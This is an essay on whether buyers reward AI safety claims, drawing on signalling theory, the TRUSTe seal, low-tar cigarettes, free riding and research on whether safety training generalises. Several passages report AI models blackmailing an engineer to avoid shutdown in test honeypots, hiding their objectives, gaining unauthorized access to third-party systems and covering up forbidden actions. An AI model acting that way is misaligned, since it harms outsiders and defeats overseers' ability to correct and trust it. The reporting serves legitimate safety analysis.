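Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, planned to offer 2,310 students in six European countries subscriptions that differ in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, subject area and image generation. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to have about 5,000 US adults each make ten choices between assistants that differ in features such as performance, monthly fee and whether a company or a public body provides them. Either pair of researchers could have added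 a safety label such as "independent testers could not get this assistant to help with biological weapons" and estimated how much it was worth to buyers.

Research on catastrophic risk has examined spending on risk reduction and messages that move people to act, rather than how labels affect purchases. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* calculates a willingness to pay from an economic model and the value that policymakers place on a life, without observing purchases. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. This result is discouraging for a catastrophic-risk label, but it is only rough evidence because joining a campaign takes more effort than picking the safer of two similar products.

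A cheap first test could reuse the lemons market but make choosing a lemon cost other participants money instead of the chooser. If people still used an accuracy score to avoid lemons, they would be responding to harm to others, and charging more for the good systems would show how much they would pay to avoid that harm. Giving each lemon a tiny chance of wiping out everybody's earnings, including the chooser's, would make the test more like a catastrophe.

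## When a safety claim can be made without the safety

Safety labels steer buyers toward safer AI only if safe companies use them more than unsafe ones do. That depends on what each kind of company must spend or risk to make the claim.

Suppose assistant A's maker has strong safeguards and assistant B's maker has weak ones. Either could invite outside testers to attack its model and then advertise the results. This would cost A's maker $20 million. It would cost B's maker $80 million, because B's maker would have to repair its safeguards before it had any results worth advertising. If the claim brings in an extra $50 million, A's maker will make it and B's maker won't, so the bank can tell from the claim which assistant is safer. A claim is informative in this way when

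safe company's cost < premium < unsafe company's cost

where the premium is all the extra profit that the claim brings in. The economist Michael Spence described the same logic in 1973 for job applicants. A degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

A slogan such as "we take safety seriously" does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one, because either can use it at almost no cost. A Super Bowl advertisement about safety is expensive, but it does not distinguish them either, because it costs both companies the same.

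### When faking pays

B's maker may have a cheaper option than repairing its safeguards. It could hire a lenient tester, publish only the attacks that failed, and make the whole exercise look rigorous. Its expected gain from this imitation is

P − k − dF

where P is the premium, k is the cost of keeping up appearances, d is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty if that happens. Suppose P is $50 million, k is $5 million and d is 0.2. With a penalty of $100 million, B's maker expects to gain 50 − 5 − 0.2 × 100 = $25 million, so it cheats. The penalty has to exceed 45/0.2 = $225 million before cheating stops paying.

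The penalty includes fines, refunds and lost customers. If exposure also eliminates the $50 million premium, the other losses need to exceed only $175 million. But the more buyers will pay for safety, the more tempting it is to make false safety claims. If the premium doubles to $100 million, the penalty has to exceed $475 million.

False claims about catastrophes are especially hard to deter with penalties because they may go unnoticed for years. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $4.5 billion. A start-up worth $100 million can't lose that much, and after a catastrophe there may be no working court to enforce the penalty.

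### The seal that untrustworthy websites bought

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested about half a million popular sites. The software entered a new email address into each site's forms to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

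| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal still did worse in a comparison of only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests, so the difference wasn't just because they were more complicated.

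A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have been more suspicious of a site after seeing the seal.

Untrustworthy sites could easily get TRUSTe's seal because TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites told it about themselves. It charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from sites it rejected. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to conclude that a site needed to change its practices. Giving an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, brought in 485 messages a week.

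In theory, visitors should learn to ignore such a seal, and websites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly or never learn. All 28 sites that had the seal in January 1998 passed SiteAdvisor's later tests, while 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that had it in January 2006 failed. The sites that joined later benefited from a reputation that the first sites had built.

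TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every successful one had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The last point has some merit, especially as Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general honesty, so it could mislead them even when a site followed every rule. TRUSTe also pointed out that Maxmoolah had left the program. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the site had held its certificate for at least 13 months and should never have had one.

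BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local branch of its parent organization. Its member sites did better than average, but only three failed, so this could be luck. Strictness did not help it commercially. It had few members and a backlog of applications, and eventually closed its privacy program to new applicants.

The US Federal Trade Commission later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014), and the final order required it to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped review (FTC, 2015). A penalty that small could hardly have deterred a company that charged some sites thousands of dollars a year.

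AI certificates could fail in the same way, because the vendors who want them also pay for them. However, the AIUC-1 standard requires quarterly test attacks on the product, whereas TRUSTe mostly took a site's word. A bank's purchasing department can also ask to see the test results, which few consumers would do before signing up for a free gift. But SiteAdvisor could count a site's junk mail within days, and nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model hides its intentions. A worthless seal for catastrophic safety could therefore last longer than TRUSTe's did.

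### Why low-tar cigarettes didn't save lives

Unlike TRUSTe's seal, which failed because untrustworthy sites bought it, low-tar cigarettes failed because of how people smoked them. Cigarette companies marketed them to smokers who worried about their health. The tar ratings came from an official test in which a machine smoked every brand in the same way, so they could be accurate for the machine and still be a poor guide to how much tar a person inhaled.

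In 1999 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, asked government agencies to review whether lower machine readings for cigarettes meant less disease. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), also known as Monograph 13, resulted from that request. It attributed falling cancer rates to fewer people smoking rather than to changes in cigarette design, according to a summary by Internet Scout. It also criticized marketing that gave smokers a false sense of security.

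Smokers of low-tar brands compensate by smoking more intensively until they get the nicotine they need. If a cigarette delivers half as much tar and nicotine per puff, a smoker who takes twice as many puffs gets the same amount of both. In *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake* (2002), a conference abstract, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds acknowledged the National Cancer Institute's conclusion that this compensation was complete for the lowest-tar brands.

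The harm from false reassurance may have outweighed the benefit of the cigarettes' design. At the time, 47 million American adults smoked and 70% of them wanted to quit, according to HealthDay. If 5% of those who wanted to quit had kept smoking because of low-tar brands, that would have been about 1.6 million people.

Compensation also occurs in AI. In Tsoy's model, businesses that rent a safer AI model do less safety work of their own. Attackers adapt too, by rewording their questions. An AI model that refuses every question on a fixed list of dangerous ones may answer reworded versions, so a good score on the list can overstate how much protection the model gives.

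The comparison with cigarettes has limits. Nearly every smoker wanted the nicotine, but hardly any bank employees want help with a weapon, so only a few users will try to get around that safeguard. Some of those will lack the skill or patience to succeed, so even an imperfect safeguard can do some good. Cigarette researchers also had decades of medical records from millions of smokers. Nobody will have such records for AI catastrophes, so false reassurance about them would be much harder to expose.

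### How safetywashing got its name

Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a July 2022 post of the same name on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He modeled it on "greenwashing," making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. His example was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl was probably not the first to use the term, since one commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

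Scholl worried that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would present their work as safety work. He didn't think all such claims were dishonest or useless. He wrote that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care.

Another commenter, Dan Hendrycks, recommended a questionnaire he had helped design, in which researchers who claim their work reduces catastrophic risk explain how. He later co-wrote the 2024 paper, also called *Safetywashing*, that applied the term to misleading benchmarks. Safetywashing in this sense doesn't require bad intentions.

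### Lies, selective truths and vague promises

A company can mislead buyers by lying, by telling only part of the truth, or by making a promise too vague to check. Vaguer claims are harder to catch. The table uses the same $50 million premium and $5 million cost of appearing safe as before, and the chances of getting caught are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed to deter it |
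|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Outside testers found no weaknesses," when they found several | 20% | Over $225 million |
| Selective truth | "Outside testers approved our model," without mentioning that they tested an easier version | 5% | Over $900 million |
| Vague promise | "We put safety first" | 1% | Over $4.5 billion |

Buyers presumably pay less for a vague promise than for a specific claim, so the penalties needed in the lower rows would be smaller. Even so, a company that wants to mislead customers usually has little reason to lie outright.

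This may be why clear examples of lying are hard to find. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026) mentions that Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe despite known risks. The allegation is unproven and concerns danger to ChatGPT's users rather than catastrophic risk. There seems to be no proven case of an AI developer lying about its protection against catastrophe.

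OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a public document about the model's training and safety, contains a well-known half-truth. It describes how GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps bots off websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped the model.

Scholl's post gives an example of a vague promise. A company training AI to use every kind of software interface called this work the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl took the argument to be that the work would collect feedback on what people want, but he guessed that it would make AI more dangerous. Nobody could prove the company wrong without knowing how every other path would turn out. A firm promise can also become vaguer, as when Anthropic recast some commitments as "public goals" in February 2026,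 according to the critical website *Longitudinal review*.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

OpenAI's omission made GPT-4 look more dangerous than it was. Quanta Magazine suggests that a frightening story may be the best advertising, because people who fear a model also marvel at it.

Critics have said the same about AI companies' warnings in general. The Independent agreed that the risks deserved attention but called a 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by AI executives and researchers, "more than a little helpful to the companies that signed it". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilization sounds capable of handling work email. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), sees the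 warnings as a demand for investment. The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender calls them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers.

Tobacco companies took the opposite approach. In December 1953, their executives decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. The difference makes commercial sense, because making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it a better product, while a model that is better at breaking into computers is probably also better at writing software.

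Critics' favorite example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company called too dangerous for public release in April 2026 and was selling with guardrails two months later. Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped in between. The warning may have been marketing, but Anthropic may also have found a real danger and spent the two months building safeguards against it. The jump in valuation doesn't show which explanation is right, because investors could have been responding to the model's ability or to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue.

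Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* offers an explanation between these two, in which Anthropic believes its own warnings and the policies it draws from them happen to suit its business. For example, Anthropic presented its decision to keep customers' data for 30 days as a defense against jailbreaks. The data would also be valuable for training, although the company said it would not train on it. But the same rule made Fable harder to sell, so the example only partly supports this explanation.

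The main reply to the critics is that frightening people is bad for business. If voters believed AI was likely to kill them, they would demand that governments shut down the industry. Business customers might prefer a supplier that called such fears exaggerated. The warnings therefore work as marketing only if people believe them enough to be impressed but not enough to act on them.

The US government did act in June 2026, when it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect government attention. He also expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours, which proved far too optimistic. A reported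 jailbreak prompted the order, so Anthropic's warnings can't have been the only cause. But Anthropic had told officials in April how dangerous Mythos was, which gave them more reason to take a jailbreak seriously.

Other critics blame Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for turning the public against AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his warnings sell it. Amodei disagrees with these critics too, and in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he attributed the public's dislike of AI to a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. He said that "actually curing cancer" would fix it and a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not.

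Both sets of critics could be partly right, because the warnings reach different audiences. Investors may hear that the technology is powerful, while voters hear that it might kill their children. The same warning can both raise a company's share price and make regulation more likely.

A company's warning is also more believable when it makes the product look worse. A company that cared only about sales might still call its model dangerously powerful, because that makes the model sound impressive. It would have less reason to admit that it might not be able to tell whether the model is safe. Anthropic came close to admitting this in its prospectus. Nolan reported that the company said its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". Prospectuses list many risks, but this one directly undermines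 a brand built on safety.

Giving up sales is even more convincing, because a company that was only pretending to worry would be reluctant to do it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, although that model's faults might have hurt its sales anyway.

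## Why buyers pay little to prevent catastrophes

Even if every safety claim were true and a bank could check them all, the bank would pay almost nothing for protection against catastrophes. Most of the benefit would go to other people, and the bank would get nearly all of its own share whether it paid or not.

### What one purchase is worth

Suppose an AI model has 10,000 equal customers and a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss by 1 in 100,000. The safeguard is worth $10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million a year to the world, or $10,000 per customer.

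Each customer would bear one hundred-thousandth of the loss, or $100 million, so the whole cut in risk is worth $1,000 a year to that customer. But its own purchase supports only one ten-thousandth of the safeguard, which is worth 10 cents a year to it. If it switches to a cheaper model, it gives up those 10 cents of protection and keeps the other $999.90, because the remaining 9,999 customers still pay. Economists call this free riding, a common problem with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them.

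If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, each customer's share is $500. If everyone paid, each would get $1,000 of protection, but none has a reason to pay alone. If the safeguard costs $50 million, each customer would pay $5,000 for the same $1,000 of protection, so even a binding agreement among them would fail. The safeguard would still save the world twice its cost, but the customers together bear only a tenth of the loss.

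A developer either keeps a safeguard or drops it, and losing one customer rarely changes that decision. This barely affects what staying is worth to the customer on average. If keeping the safeguard is worth $1,000 to them and their departure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it dropped, staying is still worth 10 cents.

Large customers have more reason to pay for a safeguard, but still not enough. Suppose one company makes 5% of all purchases and would lose $10 billion in the catastrophe. Its purchases lower its own expected loss by $5,000 a year, but its share of a $5 million safeguard is $250,000. Fear of death doesn't give individual subscribers enough reason to pay either. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and a subscriber values his life at $10 million, the whole safeguard is worth $100 a year to him, and the part he pays for is worth 1 cent.

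The developer's owners have a much stronger reason to pay than its customers do, because they decide on the whole safeguard at once. If a catastrophe would wipe out a developer worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it went public, the safeguard is worth $15 million a year to the owners. They should buy it at $5 million even if no customer contributes, but not at $50 million. This assumes that managers take such small chances seriously and that the safeguard doesn't cost more in lost sales than it saves.

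### When a safer product replaces other giving

Some buyers do pay to help strangers, as the shoppers who chose fair-trade coffee did. A safety-branded product can offer them both a private and a public benefit. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) showed that environmental products of this kind can improve or worsen the environment. The analysis also covers other products that combine the two benefits, such as socially responsible investments.

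In Kotchen's model, people can buy an ordinary product, donate directly to the public good, or buy a product that combines the two. Suppose a dollar spent on an ordinary assistant buys one unit of assistance, and a dollar donated to a group that works to prevent engineered pandemics buys one unit of risk reduction. Suppose also that a dollar spent on a safety-branded assistant buys 0.9 units of assistance and 0.2 units of risk reduction. The safety-branded assistant is good value, because the same amounts would cost $1.10 separately.

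Someone who has never donated gives up less assistance per unit of risk reduction by buying the bundle than by donating. Moving a dollar from the ordinary assistant to the bundle gives up 0.1 units of assistance and gains 0.2 units of risk reduction. Each unit of risk reduction therefore means giving up half a unit of assistance, compared with a full unit through a donation.

After switching to the bundle, someone who already donates may have to give up more assistance for each further unit of risk reduction. If she moves another dollar from the bundle to donations, she loses 0.9 units of assistance and gains only 0.8 units of risk reduction, because she also loses the 0.2 that came with the bundle. She now gives up 1.125 units of assistance per unit of risk reduction. If she thought her last ten units of risk reduction were worth 1 unit of assistance each but not 1.125, she will stop donating.

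| Buyer with $100 to spend | Before the bundle | After the bundle | Change in risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never donated | 100 units of assistance, 0 of risk reduction | 90 units of assistance, 20 of risk reduction | +20 |
| Donated $30 | 70 units of assistance, 30 of risk reduction | 90 units of assistance, 20 of risk reduction | −10 |

In general, if a dollar of the bundle buys a units of the private benefit and b units of the public one, the price of the public benefit is

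- (1 − a)/b for people who combine the bundle with the ordinary product
- a/(1 − b) for people who combine the bundle with donations.

Whenever the bundle is good value (a + b > 1), the first price is below 1 and the second is above 1. The bundle therefore tends to raise the supply of the public benefit when it attracts people who gave nothing before, and can lower it when it attracts donors. In the example, the total falls if the former donors outnumber the new contributors by more than two to one. Each donor prefers her new arrangement but provides less protection to everyone else, so people can end up worse off overall. The working-paper version of *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* finds that this can happen "under quite reasonable assumptions" and derives conditions that rule it out.

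Few businesses donate to prevent AI catastrophes, so a safety-branded assistant probably replaces little business giving. It is more likely to replace donations from individuals who worry about AI, some of whom might subscribe to a careful company's assistant and feel they had done their part. They could instead buy the cheaper assistant and donate the difference. *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (Kotchen, 2003) includes this option in an earlier version of the theory. Donations may also raise more money. In an experiment reported in *Green Electricity Markets as Mechanisms of Public-Goods Provision* (Mitra and Moore, 2017), direct voluntary contributions raised 50% more than a green electricity tariff.

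Mitra and Moore also found that people who got a "warm glow", or satisfaction from the act of giving, were more likely to join one version of the tariff. Warm glow can make a buyer pay far more than 10 cents, because it doesn't depend on how much the purchase changes the risk. For the same reason, the buyer may be just as happy with a safeguard that does nothing. A purchasing officer who spends the bank's money also has to justify the expense to colleagues who don't feel that satisfaction.

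### The overlap argument

Buyers may help prevent catastrophes even if they don't care about them. A bank wants AI agents that stay within their instructions, because an agent that opens the wrong system or deletes records costs it money. Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI also fear agents that ignore limits to finish a task. If training a model to respect the bank's limits also makes it respect limits when far more is at stake, the bank unintentionally pays for protection against catastrophe.

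The 10-cent problem then disappears only for protection that comes free with the product. Suppose a developer can choose between two ways of training its agents, and the resulting agents do equally well on every test a bank might run. One method costs $1 million more but makes the agents behave better in situations no bank will ever encounter. At 10 cents each, 10,000 customers would pay $1,000 for the improvement. A developer that cared only about sales would choose the cheaper method.

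### What safety companies can sell

An essay from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, extends the overlap argument to start-ups that sell safety tools. It concedes that "Markets are terrible at pricing safety" but argues that companies can still spread safety measures faster than charities or research groups can.

One argument for AI safety start-ups is that they can raise venture capital, and BlueDot puts venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the biggest funders of AI safety give out in a year. Another argument is that most businesses use AI through several layers of software, and a dangerous action could be stopped at each layer. BlueDot compares this to card payments, where checking for fraud only at the bank would miss chances to catch it earlier.

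BlueDot also calls revenue a "reality check", because a company with a useless product soon runs out of customers, while a research group can spend years on a problem nobody has if its funders stay interested. This is a good argument for tools that protect the customer. Suppose a start-up makes one tool that catches an assistant's factual errors and another that looks for hidden intentions in advanced models. If banks buy only the first, the start-up has learned what banks want, but not which tool does more to prevent a catastrophe. BlueDot expects many safety start-ups to drift toward more profitable work and says this is often an improvement, because the original mission may have been a poor one. But weak sales are poor evidence that a mission to reduce catastrophic risk was a bad one, since even an excellent safeguard would sell badly.

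Most of BlueDot's historical examples have the same limit. WhatsApp's encryption protects its users, and Apple's separate chip for fingerprints protects its customers. Volvo's three-point seat belt protected only Volvo's customers until the company gave away the patent. BlueDot says Volvo lost market share as a result, and that the decision saved an estimated 1 million lives. The internet company Cloudflare protects journalists' and activists' websites for free. Volvo and Cloudflare helped outsiders by giving something away, which profitable companies can afford to do but aren't forced to do by their customers.

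Safety companies have a better chance of reducing catastrophic risk when they sell to AI developers. BlueDot suggests tools for looking inside models, infrastructure for testing them, and environments for mathematically verifying software. A developer buys for the whole model, which avoids free riding among 10,000 customers, although the developer still ignores most of the harm to outsiders. Putting a tool on the market also lets governments require it, since, as BlueDot points out, they can hardly mandate a safety measure that nobody can buy.

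### Whether safety training carries over

The overlap argument depends on whether models that behave well in familiar situations also behave well in unfamiliar ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in older Claude models. The work started from earlier tests in which some models, placed in fictional scenarios, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It used three kinds of "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave: chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

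The original failure is evidence against the overlap argument, because training that satisfied chatbot customers did not produce a safe agent. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 for safety almost entirely on ordinary conversations, which had been enough when people mainly chatted with its models. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened largely because this training didn't teach the model how to act when it could use tools on its own.

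The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. About 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in these scenarios reduced its average rate of misbehavior from 22% to only 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of those brought it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it.

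A very different kind of training did carry over, using conversations the researchers wrote in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma itself. After training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the honeypots as it had after 85 million tokens of test-like examples. It also had the best overall score for misbehavior in a broader audit.

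A bank that tested both models on similar honeypots would see about one failure in 100 from each, and couldn't tell which had learned the more general lesson. But the training that generalized better used 1/28 as much data, so a developer that cared only about sales might choose it anyway. This is the best evidence for the overlap argument. Getting this result took careful work, though. In one step, Claude rewrote the assistant's advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

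Anthropic has sold models with both kinds of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

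Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found more evidence that fixes can carry over. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) adds that the fixes didn't make the models less capable. One of the ten failures was violating people's privacy, which the bank would pay to prevent.

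These fixes carried over to new tests of the same failure, but the overlap argument holds only if fixing an everyday failure also prevents a much rarer and more dangerous one. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public tests can already measure, and a model that is good at hiding its intentions would do well on such tests.

Anthropic's most recent assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The May experiments show that training can carry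 over to very different situations, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it has.

### Which catastrophic risks buyers help to reduce

Buyers' interests cover some catastrophic risks much better than others.

| Risk | What a business will pay for | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Agents that don't delete its files or open its systems without permission | Harm to outsiders, and situations too rare for customers to test |
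| Cyberattack | Finding and fixing flaws in its own software | Attackers who use the same model against others |
| Biological misuse | General resistance to jailbreaks | Help for weapon-makers that no other customer would notice |
| Loss of control | Agents that follow instructions now | A model that behaves well only until it can get away with disobeying |

Agents that exceed their instructions are the best case for the overlap argument, because the customer is often the first victim and can see what went wrong. But the customer has less reason to care when the agent harms someone else. Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests. A customer's agent could do the same to finish a job, and the customer might get good results without ever learning how. A customer that did find out would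 have a reason to care, because it might be sued.

Self-interested buying helps most against cyberattacks when many organizations use the same software. If a hospital pays to use an AI model to find a flaw in a widely used program, and the program's maker fixes it, thousands of other organizations become safer too, even if the hospital only wanted to protect itself. But the sale also encourages the developer to build models that are better at finding flaws, and attackers can use that ability too.

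Buyers do much less to prevent biological misuse. A bank gains almost nothing from a filter on dangerous biology questions, and a drug company may pay to avoid one. Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Customer demand is unlikely to explain those safeguards. The developers may have feared for their own future, expected regulation, or not wanted to help kill people.

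Loss of control overlaps with ordinary product safety as long as a misbehaving model makes visible mistakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If he is right that the danger lies mainly in later models, a customer's good experience with today's model is little evidence that later ones will be safe.

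Customers' preferences could even make a loss of control harder to detect. Lindsey warns that developers who read a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. A bank that pays by the token would probably welcome a model that reached the same answer with less writing. If that model also hid its intentions, it could pass the bank's tests and do excellent work for years, so the bank would keep renewing the contract.

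## How safety sales affect the pace of AI development

When a bank renews its contract for assistant A, A's maker gets more money for research, A is used for more work, and rival companies lose a customer they may try to win back. Each effect can raise or lower catastrophic risk.

### Safer use, and more of it

If a safeguard halves the risk of each use but the safety brand triples use, total risk still rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Such a safeguard can offset at most a doubling of use, while one that removes 90% of the risk can offset up to a tenfold increase.

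This calculation treats all the extra uses as new. Suppose instead that A's use grows from 10 million to 30 million a year, and that the extra 20 million uses would otherwise have gone to assistant B, which lacks the safeguard. The total is 30 million uses either way. If each use without the safeguard has a one in a billion chance of starting a catastrophe, the safeguard and A's growth together cut the expected number of catastrophes from 0.03 to 0.015 a year. In this example, the expected number falls as long as more than a quarter of the extra uses come from B.

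A safety brand does the most good when it takes customers from careless rivals, and the least when it leads cautious customers to use AI more. In the lemons experiment, an accuracy score mostly led people to switch systems. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, an increase that switching alone is unlikely to explain.

The sum fits misuse and runaway agents better than it fits loss of control over a future model, because that last risk depends more on what the developer builds than on how many questions customers ask.

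Customers may also check a product less once they trust it. Suppose the bank's staff catch 90% of A's dangerous actions while they are wary of it, but only 60% after it earns a good reputation. The share that gets through rises from 10% to 40%, so the number that succeed doubles even if A attempts half as many.

AI developers may trust their models more than any bank does. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. It warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that, according to the prospectus, autonomous work could also happen faster than people can review it.

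### What the revenue buys

Suppose the company selling a safety-branded AI product spends 10% of its extra revenue on safety research and 50% on making its models more capable. An extra $1 billion in revenue then pays for $100 million of safety research and $500 million of capability research. Risk falls only if a dollar of safety research lowers it more than five times as much as a dollar of capability research raises it.

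The answer changes if the $1 billion would otherwise have gone to B's maker. If that company spends 2% on safety and 58% on capability, the switch moves $80 million from capability research to safety research across the industry.

These percentages are invented, because no leading AI company appears to publish the share of its spending or computing power that goes to safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but those efforts include informing the public and lobbying for regulation as well as research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

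A published share would also be hard to interpret. Training that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files could count as either safety research or product development, and a company with a safety brand has a reason to call it safety research.

Growth can also make it expensive to slow down. Mills puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would need 11 or 12 years to bring in that much. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could probably afford a delay of a few months. But over several years, it needs sales to keep growing fast, and the most obvious way to do that is to release better models.

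### The case for a race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by succeeding, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, that Anthropic's reputation attracts good researchers and so pushes other companies to match its practices, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee AI.

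Amodei's main example is recruiting. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. The effect he describes in most detail therefore comes from hiring rather than sales, although a company that sells well can hire more people.

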